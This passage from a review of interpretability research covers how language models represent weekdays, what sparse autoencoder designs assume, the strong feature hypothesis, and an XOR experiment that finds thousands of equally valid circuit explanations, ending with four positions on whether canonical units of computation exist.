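They also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. If a position between Monday and Tuesday stood for late Monday, the time of day should move the activation around the circle. Clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but steering in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In web text, the activations clustered around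 the seven days and left the gaps empty.

The regions where steering had little effect extended outwards from each day of the week like spokes, so it seems reasonable to describe each day with one direction. But seven separate latents would leave out the order of the days, which the model apparently uses for arithmetic.

Findings about weekdays may also not apply to quantities that vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that models represent numbers as a helix, places and times as structured maps, and colours in roughly the arrangement people perceive. Some recent methods try to recover each of these curves and surfaces, called manifolds, as a whole unit. But similar shapes can arise from statistical patterns in the data, and a model can contain a circle without using it in its computation. Each proposed manifold therefore needs to be tested separately by intervening on it.

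### What each autoencoder design assumes

An autoencoder can recover only the shapes its design allows, so each design amounts to an assumption about the geometry of concepts. ReLU and TopK autoencoders, for instance, allow only positive strengths. Chen and colleagues defend this restriction because the reverse of a feature often means something different or even contradictory. Nelson and colleagues see a drawback, since trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions that a single latent with positive and negative strengths could replace. If "hot" and "cold" point in opposite directions, they need two latents when strengths must be positive, but only one when strengths can also be negative. The two designs can therefore give different numbers of features even if they describe the activations equally well.

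TopK also makes it hard to separate concepts that differ only in strength. If we ignore the constants, doubling an activation doubles every latent's reading, so the same latents stay in the top $k$. A JumpReLU latent with a high threshold could be active only for the stronger activation. Matryoshka autoencoders are built on a different assumption, that broad concepts should come before narrow ones. A concept may be missing from a dictionary because the design had no way to represent it.

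### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith separates the modest claim that networks represent many things as directions from the claim that all their computation consists of operations on such directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If this hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

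One objection to the idea of a single correct decomposition is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may not correspond to anything in the input or output.

Other knowledge may have no variable at all. Smith takes this idea, called tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program could look up a rule for how knights move, or it could have many small circuits that together produce legal knight moves without any part representing the rule. Some abilities have to work in the second way. If a player needed an inner picture of the board to choose a move, some mechanism would still have to use that picture to choose. That mechanism might use another representation,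 but the chain has to end with a mechanism that acts without one.

Smith later commented that the title of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* should have said "is wrong". Smith thinks the regress refutes versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a human meaning, and is sceptical but less certain about versions without that requirement.

The regress shows that a list of features can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that a model's features are arbitrary or that no correct list of mechanisms exists, and a list of mechanisms is closer to what weight decomposition looks for. It also doesn't measure how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Smith had also pointed out that autoencoders did not seem to converge on a fixed set of features as they grew, though the results of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg on embedding models are a partial exception.

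### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation would meet the usual standards of evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone, by deleting all the neurons and connections outside each candidate, and found 85 that made no errors. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' values. On average, 536 sets of labels fitted each circuit, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

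They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry it out. XOR has many equivalent formulas, for example:

- (p or q) and not (p and q);
- (p and not q) or (q and not p).

Someone who accepts the first formula will say that the network works out "p and q" along the way, while someone who accepts the second will not. Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

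As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. The search that started with circuits never found exactly one explanation for a network, and the one that started with algorithms did so for fewer than 2% of networks.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, but it stopped falling at about four gates. Language models perform far more varied tasks, but they also have far more parts. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

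Some of these explanations might describe the same computation in different ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a follow-up on the consequences of having no unique explanation, checked this for its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites a study in which circuits with different structures did carry out the same computation, so researchers have to check each case.

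The XOR experiment shows that the tests are too weak to identify one explanation, but stricter tests might succeed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, with a reason given for any part left out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since two quite different circuits may differ in size by a single neuron.

### Four positions

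Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the strongest case that canonical units exist and that better dictionaries will find them. Chen and colleagues pursue the same aim with a training method that provably recovers the features of data that meet their conditions. The main objection is that the proofs assume the disputed claim that activations are sums of a few items from a fixed list. The proofs also require features to occur in varied combinations, which rules out many ordinary pairs, such as "dog" and "greyhound".

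Cammarata is the clearest advocate of the view that the network's neurons are already the units, while researchers on weight decomposition look for the units in its weights. But a fixed and complete list of parts can still be at the wrong level, just as a list of a computer's transistors does not explain a program. Weight components are not tied to single neurons, but the best way to split the weights depends on the texts researchers use.

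A third view is that the right description depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for canonical units in other ways or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task. Many philosophers of science accept several explanations of one system if each answers a different question. The XOR network is the hardest case for this view, because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question and the standard of success and still found incompatible answers. If a company could choose among such answers in a safety audit, it could pick the most reassuring one.

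Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to treating usefulness as the only test of a decomposition. They doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists, and argue that a decent approximation may be enough to debug a failure or detect deception. When critics warned that distributed alignment search can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, its supporters also argued from usefulness, saying that the method's explanations still help researchers predict and control the model.

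Usefulness is easiest to measure where people already know the answer, as with prompts they have labelled harmful. Two tools that do equally well on those prompts may give different results on a kind of deception nobody has seen before, and their past scores won't show which is right. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs a "bare minimum" for some uses, including steering and oversight. People who care only about usefulness may therefore still need some of the stability that canonical units would provide.
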